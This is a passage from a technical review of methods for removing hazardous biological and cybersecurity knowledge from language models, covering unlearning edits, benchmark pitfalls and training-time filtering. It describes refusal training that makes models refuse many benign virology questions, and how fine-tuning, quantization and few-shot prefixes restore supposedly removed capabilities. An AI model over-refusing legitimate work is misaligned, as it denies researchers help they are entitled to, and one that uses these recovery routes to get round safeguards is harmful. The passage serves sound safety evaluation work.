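Granite is the model, mentioned earlier, that lost much of its general knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge. WMDP and MMLU questions both have four options, so the two losses are easier to compare as shares of what each score had above 25%:

| Edit to Granite | Threshold | Share of WMDP-Cyber lost | Share of MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected LoRA | 90% | 74% | 73% |
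| Projected LoRA | 95% | 77% | 73% |
| Projected LoRA | 99% | 38% | 33% |
| Closed-form | 90% | 72% | 64% |
| Closed-form | 95% | 52% | 41% |
| Closed-form | 99% | 18% | 16% |

Every edit removed only slightly more of the hazardous knowledge than of everything else. The closed-form edit to Gemma at the 90% threshold was more selective, but the tradeoff was still poor, since it removed 38% of the hazardous knowledge and 23% of everything else.

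One likely reason is that the protected queries were about dual-use subjects, whereas MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law and history. An edit can damage performance on any of those through directions that the dual-use queries rarely use. Adding general text to the benign set would help but leave fewer free directions for the edit. The results therefore don't prove that hazardous and general knowledge are inseparable in Granite.

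The paper's benign score measures how often the model complied with benign queries, not whether its answers were correct, so it would not have revealed the damage. At the 95% threshold, the score stayed at 99.6% or higher for every model. Granite's benign score rose from 99.6% to 99.8% under projected LoRA while its MMLU score fell by 20 points. On Qwen, a control edit without the projection also left the benign score unchanged, so the score gives no evidence that the projection protected anything.

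That control, the edit without the projection, also resisted one kind of attack better. When Ronchetti placed up to four benign questions and answers before a hazardous query, Qwen answered an average of 22.6% of the hazardous queries before any edit, 10.0% after projected LoRA and 1.3% after the unprojected edit. Ronchetti suggests that the unprojected edit disrupted the model's processing of the benign examples. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing whether the model still answered benign questions correctly.

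The paper also reports that 100 steps of further training on hazardous text did not reverse either variant's effect. But that test used Qwen, where the edits had lowered the WMDP-Cyber score by only about one point, or roughly 20 of 1,987 questions, so the model had almost nothing to relearn.

### NSRU and the loss on retained text

Several months earlier, *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had combined the same kind of projection with a more elaborate training objective. Its method, NSRU, also filters the input of a LoRA addition through N. The objective trains the model to give a prepared safe response to each hazardous query, to assign low probability to the original answer and, through a retention loss, to keep predicting benign text well.

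On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, NSRU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.6% to 27.3%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. Average accuracy on the MMLU subjects close to the hazard, such as college biology and genetics, fell from 64.9% to 63.9%. For cybersecurity, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 44.7% to 27.7%, and on neighbouring subjects from 55.3% to 52.3%. These results are much better than those of Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, and the check on neighbouring knowledge measures correct answers.

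The projection probably deserves little of the credit. Ju and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time in a test where the model had to forget facts about invented authors. They scored its answers about the other authors from 0 to 1, by how closely the wording matched the correct answers:

| Version | Score on retained authors | General utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.963 | 0.686 |
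| Without the projection | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| Without the retention loss | 0.297 | 0 |

Without the retention loss, the model lost most of what it should have kept, even with the projection. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning has no retention loss, which may explain much of what happened to Granite. The models and hazards differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The same experiment shows that training a model to give safe responses can hide knowledge. When trained without the part of the method that makes the original answer unlikely, the model imitated the safe responses more closely than it did with the full method, but the researchers could still extract most of the answers it was meant to forget.

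### ZeroUnlearn and the output side

A projection can also act on a matrix's outputs. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records the outputs of a feed-forward matrix for the facts to be forgotten. It then multiplies the matrix by a second one, whose outputs are always perpendicular to the recorded ones and which steers the forgotten facts towards a neutral output, such as the signal to stop writing. The solution has a closed form.

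After the edit, the layer's output has no component along any of the old outputs, whatever the input. This makes the forgetting thorough, but it also makes those directions unavailable for benign text that needs them. Removing 50 facts removes at most 50 directions out of thousands, but the loss could be serious for a hazard that shares many of its outputs with virology.

For larger numbers of facts, Lin and colleagues use a second version that adds a change to the matrix, restricted to the null space of activations from a large sample of general knowledge. In a test with 1,000 facts on Llama-3.2-3B, the average probability of the original answer fell from 22.1% to 0%, and for rephrased questions it fell from 19.6% to 5.1%. The score on neighbouring facts also fell, from 20.6% to 12.4%.

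On a second dataset, the probability of the original answers fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%, while the neighbouring score fell from 29.6% to 25.3%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly in both cases. The edit therefore largely preserved performance on general text but damaged knowledge close to the target, which is Ronchetti's objection to null spaces computed from generic text. ZeroUnlearn's targets were ordinary facts, so these results don't show how it would handle hazardous ones.

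### CIR and the common part of an update

Of these methods, CIR is the most similar to partialling out. It is described in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025). Sondej and Yang found that when a model unlearns "The capital of France is Paris", it also unlearns that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Most of the many ways to make "Paris" less likely in that sentence, such as forgetting what "capital" means, also affect other facts.

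The reason lies in how training changes a weight matrix. Each token contributes the product of two vectors, its activation a and a gradient g, which indicates how the matrix's output should change. Both are largely the same from one fact to the next. CIR therefore removes the common part of each before multiplying them:

update = (g − common part of g) × (a − common part of a)ᵀ

The common part consists of the vector's components along the average and along the directions of greatest variation (24 for activations and 36 for gradients). CIR subtracts this part, much as partialling out W subtracts what W predicts. But W is a label someone chose, whereas CIR treats whatever is frequent as benign.

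Sondej and Yang got their best results by computing the common directions from the hazardous texts themselves. This protects anything that all those texts share, even if it is dangerous. The mean-difference direction instead targets what hazardous texts have in common. CIR is therefore better suited to removing a list of specific facts than a general skill that all the hazardous texts use.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with biological and cybersecurity facts from WMDP, the researchers stopped CIR as soon as the model's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1%. Under the same limit, no competing method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they let the other methods raise the loss by 3%. After further training meant to restore the knowledge, CIR still reduced accuracy more than 30 times as much as the best competitor. The ratio is so large partly because the competitor had almost no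 lasting effect.

### ELM and RMU

The methods above constrain where the weights may change. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) instead specifies how the edited model should write. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, run the original model on each hazardous text three times: once as it is, once after a prefix attributing the text to an expert in bioweapons, and once after a prefix attributing it to a novice. The target probability for each next token is then proportional to

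P(token) × (P(token | novice) / P(token | expert))^η

where η sets the strength of the edit. If a token has a probability of 20% after the expert prefix and 5% after the novice one, its target is multiplied by a quarter when η = 1, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. LoRA additions in the early layers learn to match these targets, and a retention loss keeps the model's predictions on other text the same.

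The comparison uses the same text in both runs, so the text's subject largely cancels out and the ratio reflects expertise. But an expert in bioweapons also knows more ordinary virology than a novice, so the ratio probably also makes some benign technical terms less likely.

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which was introduced alongside WMDP in 2024 and became a common baseline. RMU trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text match a random vector. Ju and colleagues also tested RMU on Zephyr, with a very different result:

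| Method | Tested by | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gandikota and colleagues | 64.4% | 58.5% |
| RMU | Gandikota and colleagues | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| ELM | Gandikota and colleagues | 29.7% | 56.6% |
| None | Ju and colleagues | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| RMU | Ju and colleagues | 24.7% | 23.0% |
| NSRU | Ju and colleagues | 27.3% | 56.5% |

RMU lowers MMLU by a single point in one paper and destroys the model in the other. The difference must come from how the researchers set up RMU, so NSRU's large advantage over it is weak evidence about either method. RMU does seem fragile, though. On Llama 3 8B, Gandikota and colleagues found that it lowered the biology score only from 71.2% to 49.4%, while MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. On Zephyr, RMU's text on hazardous subjects was also less fluent than ELM's.

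ELM worked on larger models too. On Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, it reduced the biology score from 82.7% to 33.1% and the cybersecurity score from 61.8% to 27.1%, while MMLU fell from 80.8% to 78.4%. So hazardous scores can drop sharply without general scores falling as much as they did for Granite. Unlike Ju and colleagues, Gandikota and colleagues do not report neighbouring subjects separately in their main comparison.

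After ELM, all the Llama 3 and Qwen models tested score between 32% and 34% in biology, whether they have 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. They score between 26% and 29% in cybersecurity. The models would score about 33% in biology if they had lost the hazardous knowledge but could still use ordinary biology to rule out one wrong option per question. They could also score about 33% if the edit had left some of the hazardous knowledge in place.

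## Testing that the hazard is gone and the benign ability remains

A developer needs more than WMDP scores to tell whether ELM removed the hazardous knowledge. Tests of benign ability come first because a model that has collapsed shows no hazardous ability on any test.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benign questions on the hazard's own subject | Damage to neighbouring knowledge | Damage elsewhere |
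| 2. General knowledge and ordinary text | Broad damage | The loss of a single subject |
| 3. Hazardous multiple-choice questions | Whether the model can pick out the right answer | Whether it could help with practical work |
| 4. Open requests, hazardous and benign | Whether the model answers, and how well | What a model that refuses knows |
| 5. Hazardous questions in other formats | Whether the result depends on wording | How the model responds to formats nobody tried |
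| 6. The same tests after compression | Whether rounding the weights undoes the edit | The effect of other compression methods |
| 7. Hazardous questions after further training | How much ability a given amount of training restores | What a more determined attempt would restore |

These tests measure what the model can do, which audits of its activations cannot.

### Benign ability next to the hazard

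Unlearning does the most damage close to its target. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made models unlearn 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages, one set at a time. With gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the target text worse, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about the target passages, by 3.6 on other passages about the same subject and by 2.9 on other subjects. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that answers to individual benign examples deteriorated more the closer the model's representation of the example was to its representations of the target. When Wybitul and colleagues removed biology from their models, the models lost more ability in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in less related subjects.

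If an edit lowered a model's virology score from 55% to 25%, an MMLU average that weights all subjects equally would fall by only half a point. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The model could still have lost much of its ordinary computer security knowledge.

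*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) scored hazardous and neighbouring subjects separately, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions for the first and MMLU's questions on virology, college biology and computer security for the second. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU removed 48.4% of the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions and 27.9% on the neighbouring ones. Guessing still earns 25%, so even collapsed models lost only 55–59% of their accuracy on each set. Taking that loss as the maximum, RMU removed more than 80% of the hazardous knowledge and nearly half of the neighbouring knowledge. The model predicted general Wikipedia text as well as before, so a test on ordinary text would have missed the damage.

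A comparison of 12 unlearning methods also measured how much each edit changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to its weights, on hazardous and on neighbouring text. The gap between the two changes was almost uncorrelated with the gap in accuracy (−0.13). This measure may reveal hidden side effects, but it can't replace testing the model with questions.

### ConceptGuard

Benign questions from the same subfield can still differ from the hazardous ones in difficulty and topic. Matched pairs reduce these differences. Kale and Harris (2026) built 2,583 pairs in *ConceptGuard*, covering 68 concepts with both harmful and benign uses, such as encryption and social engineering.

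The dataset of paired requests started from a public collection of harmful requests with answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each request with a concept, leaving out activities that are malicious in themselves, such as bioterrorism. Two annotators merged narrow concepts into broader ones and discarded unclear cases. For each remaining request, GPT-5 wrote a benign question about the same concept and an answer of similar length and structure. For example, a request for a script to steal user data is paired with a question about how to protect such data.

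Kale and Harris trained models on both halves of the pairs and then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. GPT-5.4 scored the responses from 0 to 1, for harmfulness on the harmful requests and for helpfulness on the benign ones. The difference between the two scores is the contextual separation. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include two reference models that used no unlearning:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
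|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed almost all of the model's hazardous capability, but only by damaging the model so much that it was almost useless. RMU had the highest separation of the four unlearning methods, but only 50% of the separation of the model that was not trained on the harmful half. On Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters, RMU reached a separation of 0.53.

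How well a concept was separated depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. Automation was among the three worst-separated concepts on Llama under all four methods, but among the three best on a small Qwen model under three of them. A developer therefore can't rely on results published for another model.

ConceptGuard has several weaknesses as a test of capability removal. Different models wrote the harmful and benign answers, so an edited model might separate them by style. The benign questions tend to be about defence, whereas a vaccine researcher may need the same technique as an attacker. The models had also learned the harmful answers only shortly before unlearning them. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that removing recently added examples may require little change to a model, unlike removing a capability spread throughout it. To test the removal of a pathogen hazard,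 a developer would have to write new pairs of harmful and benign questions about the same organism and technique, and have experts check whether the benign answers are correct.

### Requests that mix the two

Some requests involve both benign and hazardous knowledge. Whether Botox is suitable for treating migraines is a medical question, but botulinum toxin is also a potential weapon. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this overlap by putting a hazardous question and an unrelated harmless one in the same prompt, then measuring how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question the edited model still gave. On questions from WMDP, this score was three to six times lower than when the harmless question appeared alone, under all five unlearning methods.

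Part of that drop may come from asking two questions at once, but the main results don't include the unedited model's score on the combined prompts. Anyone repeating the test should measure that score first.

Hu and colleagues also replaced wrong options in MMLU questions with terms common in the hazardous texts, leaving the correct answers unchanged. Most methods scored about as well as before, but RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. An edit this sensitive to vocabulary would make the model less useful to a nurse or vaccine researcher who uses the same words.

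### Ability and willingness

Whether a model agrees to help with a hazardous request doesn't show whether it can answer correctly. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, distinguish four kinds of biological evaluation: what a model knows, which research tasks it can do, which requests it refuses, and how much it improves people's performance.

One benchmark tests whether a model refuses hazardous prompts and answers benign ones. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, of which a model should refuse 398 for general users and answer 144. Some of the benign prompts ask for general or widely known information about risky subjects, so they can show whether a model refuses too much. The benchmark doesn't measure what a model knows about the questions it refuses.

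WMDP measures what a model knows, regardless of whether it is willing to help. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that WMDP counts the option with the highest predicted probability as the model's answer, so the model never has to agree to help. Its results can therefore differ sharply from those of refusal tests. For example, Ronchetti's edit made Qwen refuse most hazardous queries but hardly lowered its WMDP score.

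A model's internal signals don't cleanly show whether it is refusing out of ignorance or for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two types of refusal share a common core, with further parts specific to each. For open-ended requests, graders should record refusals, wrong answers and correct answers separately. A developer can also apply the same edit to an internal version of the model that has had no refusal training, so that refusals don't hide what it knows.

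Testing a model's knowledge does not measure how much it helps people in practice. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology laboratory work with or without help from a language model. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, but many participants in both groups failed to finish, which made a benefit harder to detect. It used models from mid-2025, and current models are much stronger.

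### Other formats

Unlearning results can change when testers rephrase a question, translate it or make a multiple-choice question open-ended. An edit may have trained the model to fail in only one format. Developers should test the same hazardous facts as multiple-choice questions, short answers and troubleshooting problems, and in more than one language. BioTIER also varies the length, tone and directness of its prompts, and the apparent skill of the person asking. The format with the highest score on hazardous questions matters most, because users can choose how to ask.

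### Compression

Companies usually compress a model before deploying it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and four bits allow only 16 levels. If an edit moves a weight by much less than the gap between levels, the weight will usually round to the same value as it would have without the edit.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) calculated in *Forgetting That Sticks* that an edit spread over all 8 billion weights of a Llama model can change them by at most about two millionths per weight without doing much damage to benign ability. That is roughly 380 times smaller than the narrowest gap between the levels to which 4-bit compression rounds weights. They cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues that found such compression could restore up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge.

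Their own results are more mixed. They tested six existing methods on two models and three kinds of hazard. Compression raised accuracy on the hazardous questions in 21 of the 36 cases, left it unchanged in nine and lowered it in six. Most of the increases were below four percentage points, and they treat a change of 1.6 points as within measurement error.

A few increases were serious. One null-space projection method lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.7% to 33.3%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.1% to 71.5%. Compression then raised accuracy on the hazardous questions to 44.3%, reversing more than half of the drop, which a developer who tested only the uncompressed model would have missed.

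Sadhu and colleagues propose MANSU, which edits a small part of the network and enlarges each tiny change until it should survive the rounding done in compression. In their main tests, compression never raised accuracy on hazardous questions after MANSU. But Llama still answered 43.0% of the biology questions correctly before compression and 39.0% after it, well above guessing. An edit can therefore survive compression without having removed the hazard. All these results are for one 4-bit format, so a developer should test each format it plans to use.

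### Further training

Further training can restore a capability that seemed to be gone from an edited model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that dozens of training steps have consistently undone state-of-the-art unlearning. Papers that propose defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, but in other teams' tests the best defences last only several hundred steps.

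Ataee and Triantafillou gave the edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same modest amount of further training. Five methods had changed the model without destroying it, and the models they produced regained 6 to 30 percentage points on the hazardous questions. The model edited with RMU regained 27 points, roughly everything RMU had removed. The collapsed models regained at most 1.2 points because they had lost most of their abilities. A low recovery figure is therefore a good sign only if the model has passed the benign tests.

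Harmless training can also restore the hazardous ability by accident. In Hu and colleagues' tests, training on text that contained none of the hazardous answers still restored some of them, and text closer to the hazardous subject generally restored more. A company that trains an edited model on its own biology documents should therefore retest it for the hazardous ability afterwards.

The result should take the form of a recovery rate:

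(score after further training − score after the edit) / (score before the edit − score after the edit)

Some of the gain may come from new learning. Giving the same training to a comparable model that never saw the hazardous texts would show how much.

### Measuring selectivity

Dividing the benign points lost by the hazardous points lost shows how selectively an edit removed the hazard. The ratio is 0 if the benign ability is intact, 1 if both abilities fell equally, and above 1 if the benign ability fell more. Su and colleagues define a similar ratio using perplexity, dividing the logarithm of its increase on benign text by the logarithm of its increase on the target text.

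In the gradient ascent test described above, average perplexities on passages about the same subject give a ratio of about 0.78, while question scores give 3.6/9.3 = 0.39. A report should therefore state which measure it uses and which benign set it compares with the hazard.

*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) uses a difference instead, subtracting the benign loss from the amount of target signal removed. An edit that removes 30 percentage points of hazardous ability and 10 of benign ability would score 20. A gentler edit that removes 10 and 1 would score only 9, although it removes much less benign ability per hazardous point. Strong edits score better on the difference and weak ones often score better on the ratio, so either measure alone can mislead.

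The remedy is to test the same edit at several strengths. Wybitul and colleagues did this with five runs per setting and compared benign losses at the same level of forgetting. They stopped each edit when the model predicted biology slightly worse than a model trained without biology, since anything beyond that is general damage. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), which removes mathematical reasoning, shows why repeated runs matter. The edited model still gave 41 correct answers out of 150 at the weakest setting, but it gave the same number in one of the three runs at the stronger setting the paper selected.

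A baseline is also necessary, because almost any damage to the model lowers the hazardous score. Sadhu and colleagues compared MANSU with the same procedure applied to a randomly chosen part of the network of the same size. MANSU lowered Llama's score on hazardous biology questions by 33.3 points and its MMLU score by 3.0, a ratio of 0.09 MMLU points lost per hazardous point. The random choice lowered them by 26.3 and 13.3, a ratio of 0.51. This baseline still trains the model to forget, so it tests only the choice of which part to edit. Adding random noise to the weights gives a baseline without that training.

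### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer tests an edit at three strengths, then adds random noise to three other copies of the model, enough to lower their hazardous scores by the same amounts. Every question has four options.

| Version | Hazardous | Benign virology | General | Virology points lost per hazardous point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
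| Original | 65% | 70% | 62% | – |
| Weak edit | 55% | 69% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Medium edit | 40% | 65% | 61% | 0.20 |
| Strong edit | 30% | 56% | 59% | 0.40 |
| Weak noise | 55% | 59% | 53% | 1.10 |
| Medium noise | 40% | 43% | 41% | 1.08 |
| Strong noise | 30% | 31% | 31% | 1.11 |

The step from the medium to the strong edit is barely selective. It lowers the hazardous score by another 10 points and the virology score by another 9, a ratio of 0.9. This isn't visible in the strong edit's overall ratio of 0.40, which looks much better than random damage, or in the general score, which falls by only two points over the same step.

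The number of questions limits how much the developer can conclude. Suppose the virology test has 400 questions, and the medium edit turns 28 correct answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The net loss is 20 answers, or 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 8 points. If we ignore the uncertainty in the hazardous score, the true ratio could be from 0.08 to 0.32. If the developer used a different set of 400 questions before and after the edit, the interval would be much wider and would include zero.

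The developer chooses the medium edit and tests it further. After compression, the hazardous score rises to 46% and virology falls to 64%, so the ratio of virology points lost to hazardous points removed worsens to 6/19 = 0.32. After a fixed amount of further training, the hazardous score reaches 60%, so the model has recovered (60 − 40)/(65 − 40) = 80% of the points the edit removed.

### Models behind an interface and open weights

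Whether a recovery rate of 80% is acceptable depends on who can train the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, users who can only send it text cannot compress it or change its weights. An edit that leaves most of the knowledge in the weights can still reduce how much of it those users obtain. The edit adds protection alongside refusals and monitoring, and the company can strengthen or withdraw it later. The inference-time method mentioned earlier doesn't change the weights, but that is no disadvantage in this setting.

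Some companies let customers train a hosted model on their own data. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents an edit that doesn't withstand such training, but the company can largely restore its effect by applying it again afterwards. For a hosted model, success means the hazardous score stays low in every format users can try, in the version they reach, and after any training the company permits. Meeting this standard no longer provides protection if the weights are stolen.

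After releasing a model's weights openly, a developer can't recall them or reapply an edit. Anyone who downloads the model can compress it or train it further, so a shallow edit offers little protection against a capable attacker. The tests must cover a range of serious recovery attempts, and the developer should report how much hazardous ability returns at each level of effort. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of such tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models.

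A low hazardous-capability score before release can't replace these tests. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even complete removal of the information at release doesn't by itself guarantee slow recovery. Making a model resist relearning can also reduce its benign ability. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods after tuning them all to score about 25% on WMDP. The one designed to resist relearning had an MMLU accuracy of 41.4%, compared with 54.2% for the paper's own method.

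When a model's weights are open, the natural comparison is with a similar model that never learned the hazardous capability. If the edited model regains the capability much faster than that model acquires it, the edit has mostly hidden the capability instead of removing it.

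## What to do when too much is shared to separate after training

The checks can rule out an edit because the labels overlap too much or because the two displacements are nearly parallel. A developer who can still change the training run can address parallel displacements, because training determines their directions. Better training does not help with overlapping labels. If nobody can say which virology papers are hazardous, a filter cannot sort them any better than a regression can, and the developer has to remove or restrict the whole subject.

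Training adjusts whichever weights lower the loss on the current text, and nothing in that process keeps weaponization and virology in different weights. Many weights end up serving both, so an edit made after training can't avoid the overlap. During training, the developer can withhold hazardous text, so that the model never learns what is specific to it, or control which weights that text may change. The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues suggests that the second method works, since models trained to keep biology separate generally lost less other knowledge when they unlearned it. However, the knowledge a model retains still sets a floor on how much hazardous capability remains.

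### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to WMDP's biology questions, and treated any training document with at least two of those terms as suspect. Their strong filter removed every suspect document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version removed only 4.96% in the final phase, where it kept suspect documents that a small classifier classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

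Filtering brought the models close to chance on hazardous biology questions when they could not see the answer options, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best methods applied after training could resist.

The evidence on benign virology is much thinner. O'Brien and colleagues measured benign biology knowledge with high-school and college questions. They left out virology because it overlaps with WMDP, but it is the subject a filter like this is most likely to damage. When the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless (44% precision, as cited in *Beyond Data Filtering* by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

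Filtered models can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested worked when someone both trained the model further and gave it a passage containing the answer.

Ten thousand steps are also inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but its predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Restoring the ability to model viral sequences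 cost $47 to $79.

Predictions became much worse for retroviruses but hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. A developer who looked only at the average across viruses would have overestimated the protection against influenza.

### Filtering tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise when a benign paper contains one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter single tokens instead. In their most effective version, they replace each flagged token with a placeholder and never train the model to predict it. Models of the size they trained are too weak to test on real hazards, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to keep biology.

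At the same loss on medical text, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did. It also removed more of the medical capability. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and about the same on other subjects. As with unlearning, filtering did the most damage to the benign knowledge most closely related to the target.

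### Suppressing the hazard during training

The removed documents can also serve as negative examples. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text, again as a stand-in for a hazard. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters. Losses are given as increases over the loss of a model trained on all the text, and the ratio is the increase for biology divided by the increase for medicine.

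| Method | Loss on medical questions | Loss on biology questions | Ratio | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.35 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.33 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 0.14 | 2.09 million |

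Suppression was the most selective method, and undoing it took about 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone. Its ratio fell steadily as model size increased, from 0.26 in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models take longer to develop separate representations of medicine and other subjects, so suppression damages features that those subjects share.

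The timing of suppression affects how much biology survives. In models with 521 million parameters, suppressing medicine from the start of training raised the loss on biology questions by 0.70. Starting 60% of the way through, with the same number of suppression steps and about the same general loss, raised it by 1.02 but made medicine somewhat harder to relearn. The biology results are consistent with the idea that suppression does less damage to biology if it begins before the two subjects come to share weights.

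Even the best result is a modest barrier, because undoing it takes 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used to train the model.

### Putting capabilities in removable parameters

A developer may want to give vaccine researchers a capability but withhold it from the public. With data filtering, this requires training a second model. Alternatively, the developer can train one model on all the text and control which weights each part of the text can change.

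Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, reserving some attention heads and neurons for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. When training on articles they were confident were not about biology, they switched the reserved weights off, so the model learned to predict that text without them. Unlabelled articles updated all the weights. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removed more biology knowledge than data filtering did, for the same loss of knowledge in neighbouring subjects. Training was about 6% less efficient. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, as many as after the strictest filter and seven times as many as after the unlearning method RMU.

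Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend this to several capabilities in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer, beside a large core that is always active. A batch of virology text passes through both the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the core only half the time. Updating the core less often isolates the subject better but makes the model worse at it. The developer can withhold virology by switching off its module.

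The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialized code. With four modules, one training run yields 16 combinations of capabilities, whereas filtering requires a separate run for each. Roland and colleagues compared five of these combinations with separately filtered models. GRAM scored about the same as the filtered models on general, retained and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. It used at most 10% more active parameters in the layers that contain the modules.

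Another alternative, which came closer to GRAM's performance, is to train a core model without the restricted subjects and then add a LoRA adapter for each one. The adapters matched GRAM when used one at a time, but performance generally fell when several were active. GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules switched on.

GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues measured removal by how much of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the removed text equally well, so a lower figure means more was removed. With only half the training data labelled, the figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for both filtering and adapters. A likely reason is that once labelled texts have made a module specialize in virology, unlabelled virology texts mostly change that module too. Tolerance of missing labels is useful for removing hazardous capabilities,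 because nobody can label a whole training set correctly.

GRAM's virology module learned from the virology research literature, harmless papers included, so a user without access to the module loses all of that knowledge. These results therefore do not show that GRAM can separate weaponization from virology. It separates virology from everything else, which share less with each other than weaponization and virology do. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when capabilities overlap heavily. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, measured only how well the models predict text, and do not know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the modules.

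### Marking hazardous knowledge

Token Inoculation leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make refusals more precise. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, continue training a finished chat model on biology papers, with a special token in front of each hazardous sentence. They then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the token comes before the answer and to refuse when the token is absent. The provider never inserts the token for ordinary users, so they get the refusal.

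The control is a model trained on the same refusals but not on the hazardous answers. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Refusals count as wrong answers, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% | 97 of 166 |
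| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 33 of 166 |

Refusal training alone made the model refuse more than half of the ordinary virology questions. Token Inoculation reduced this to a fifth, which is still a lot for a virologist, and the model refused 30% when it had to write its own answers. Results also varied between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, Token Inoculation left WMDP accuracy at 30.2% and lowered the MMLU score from 71.9% to 56.2%.

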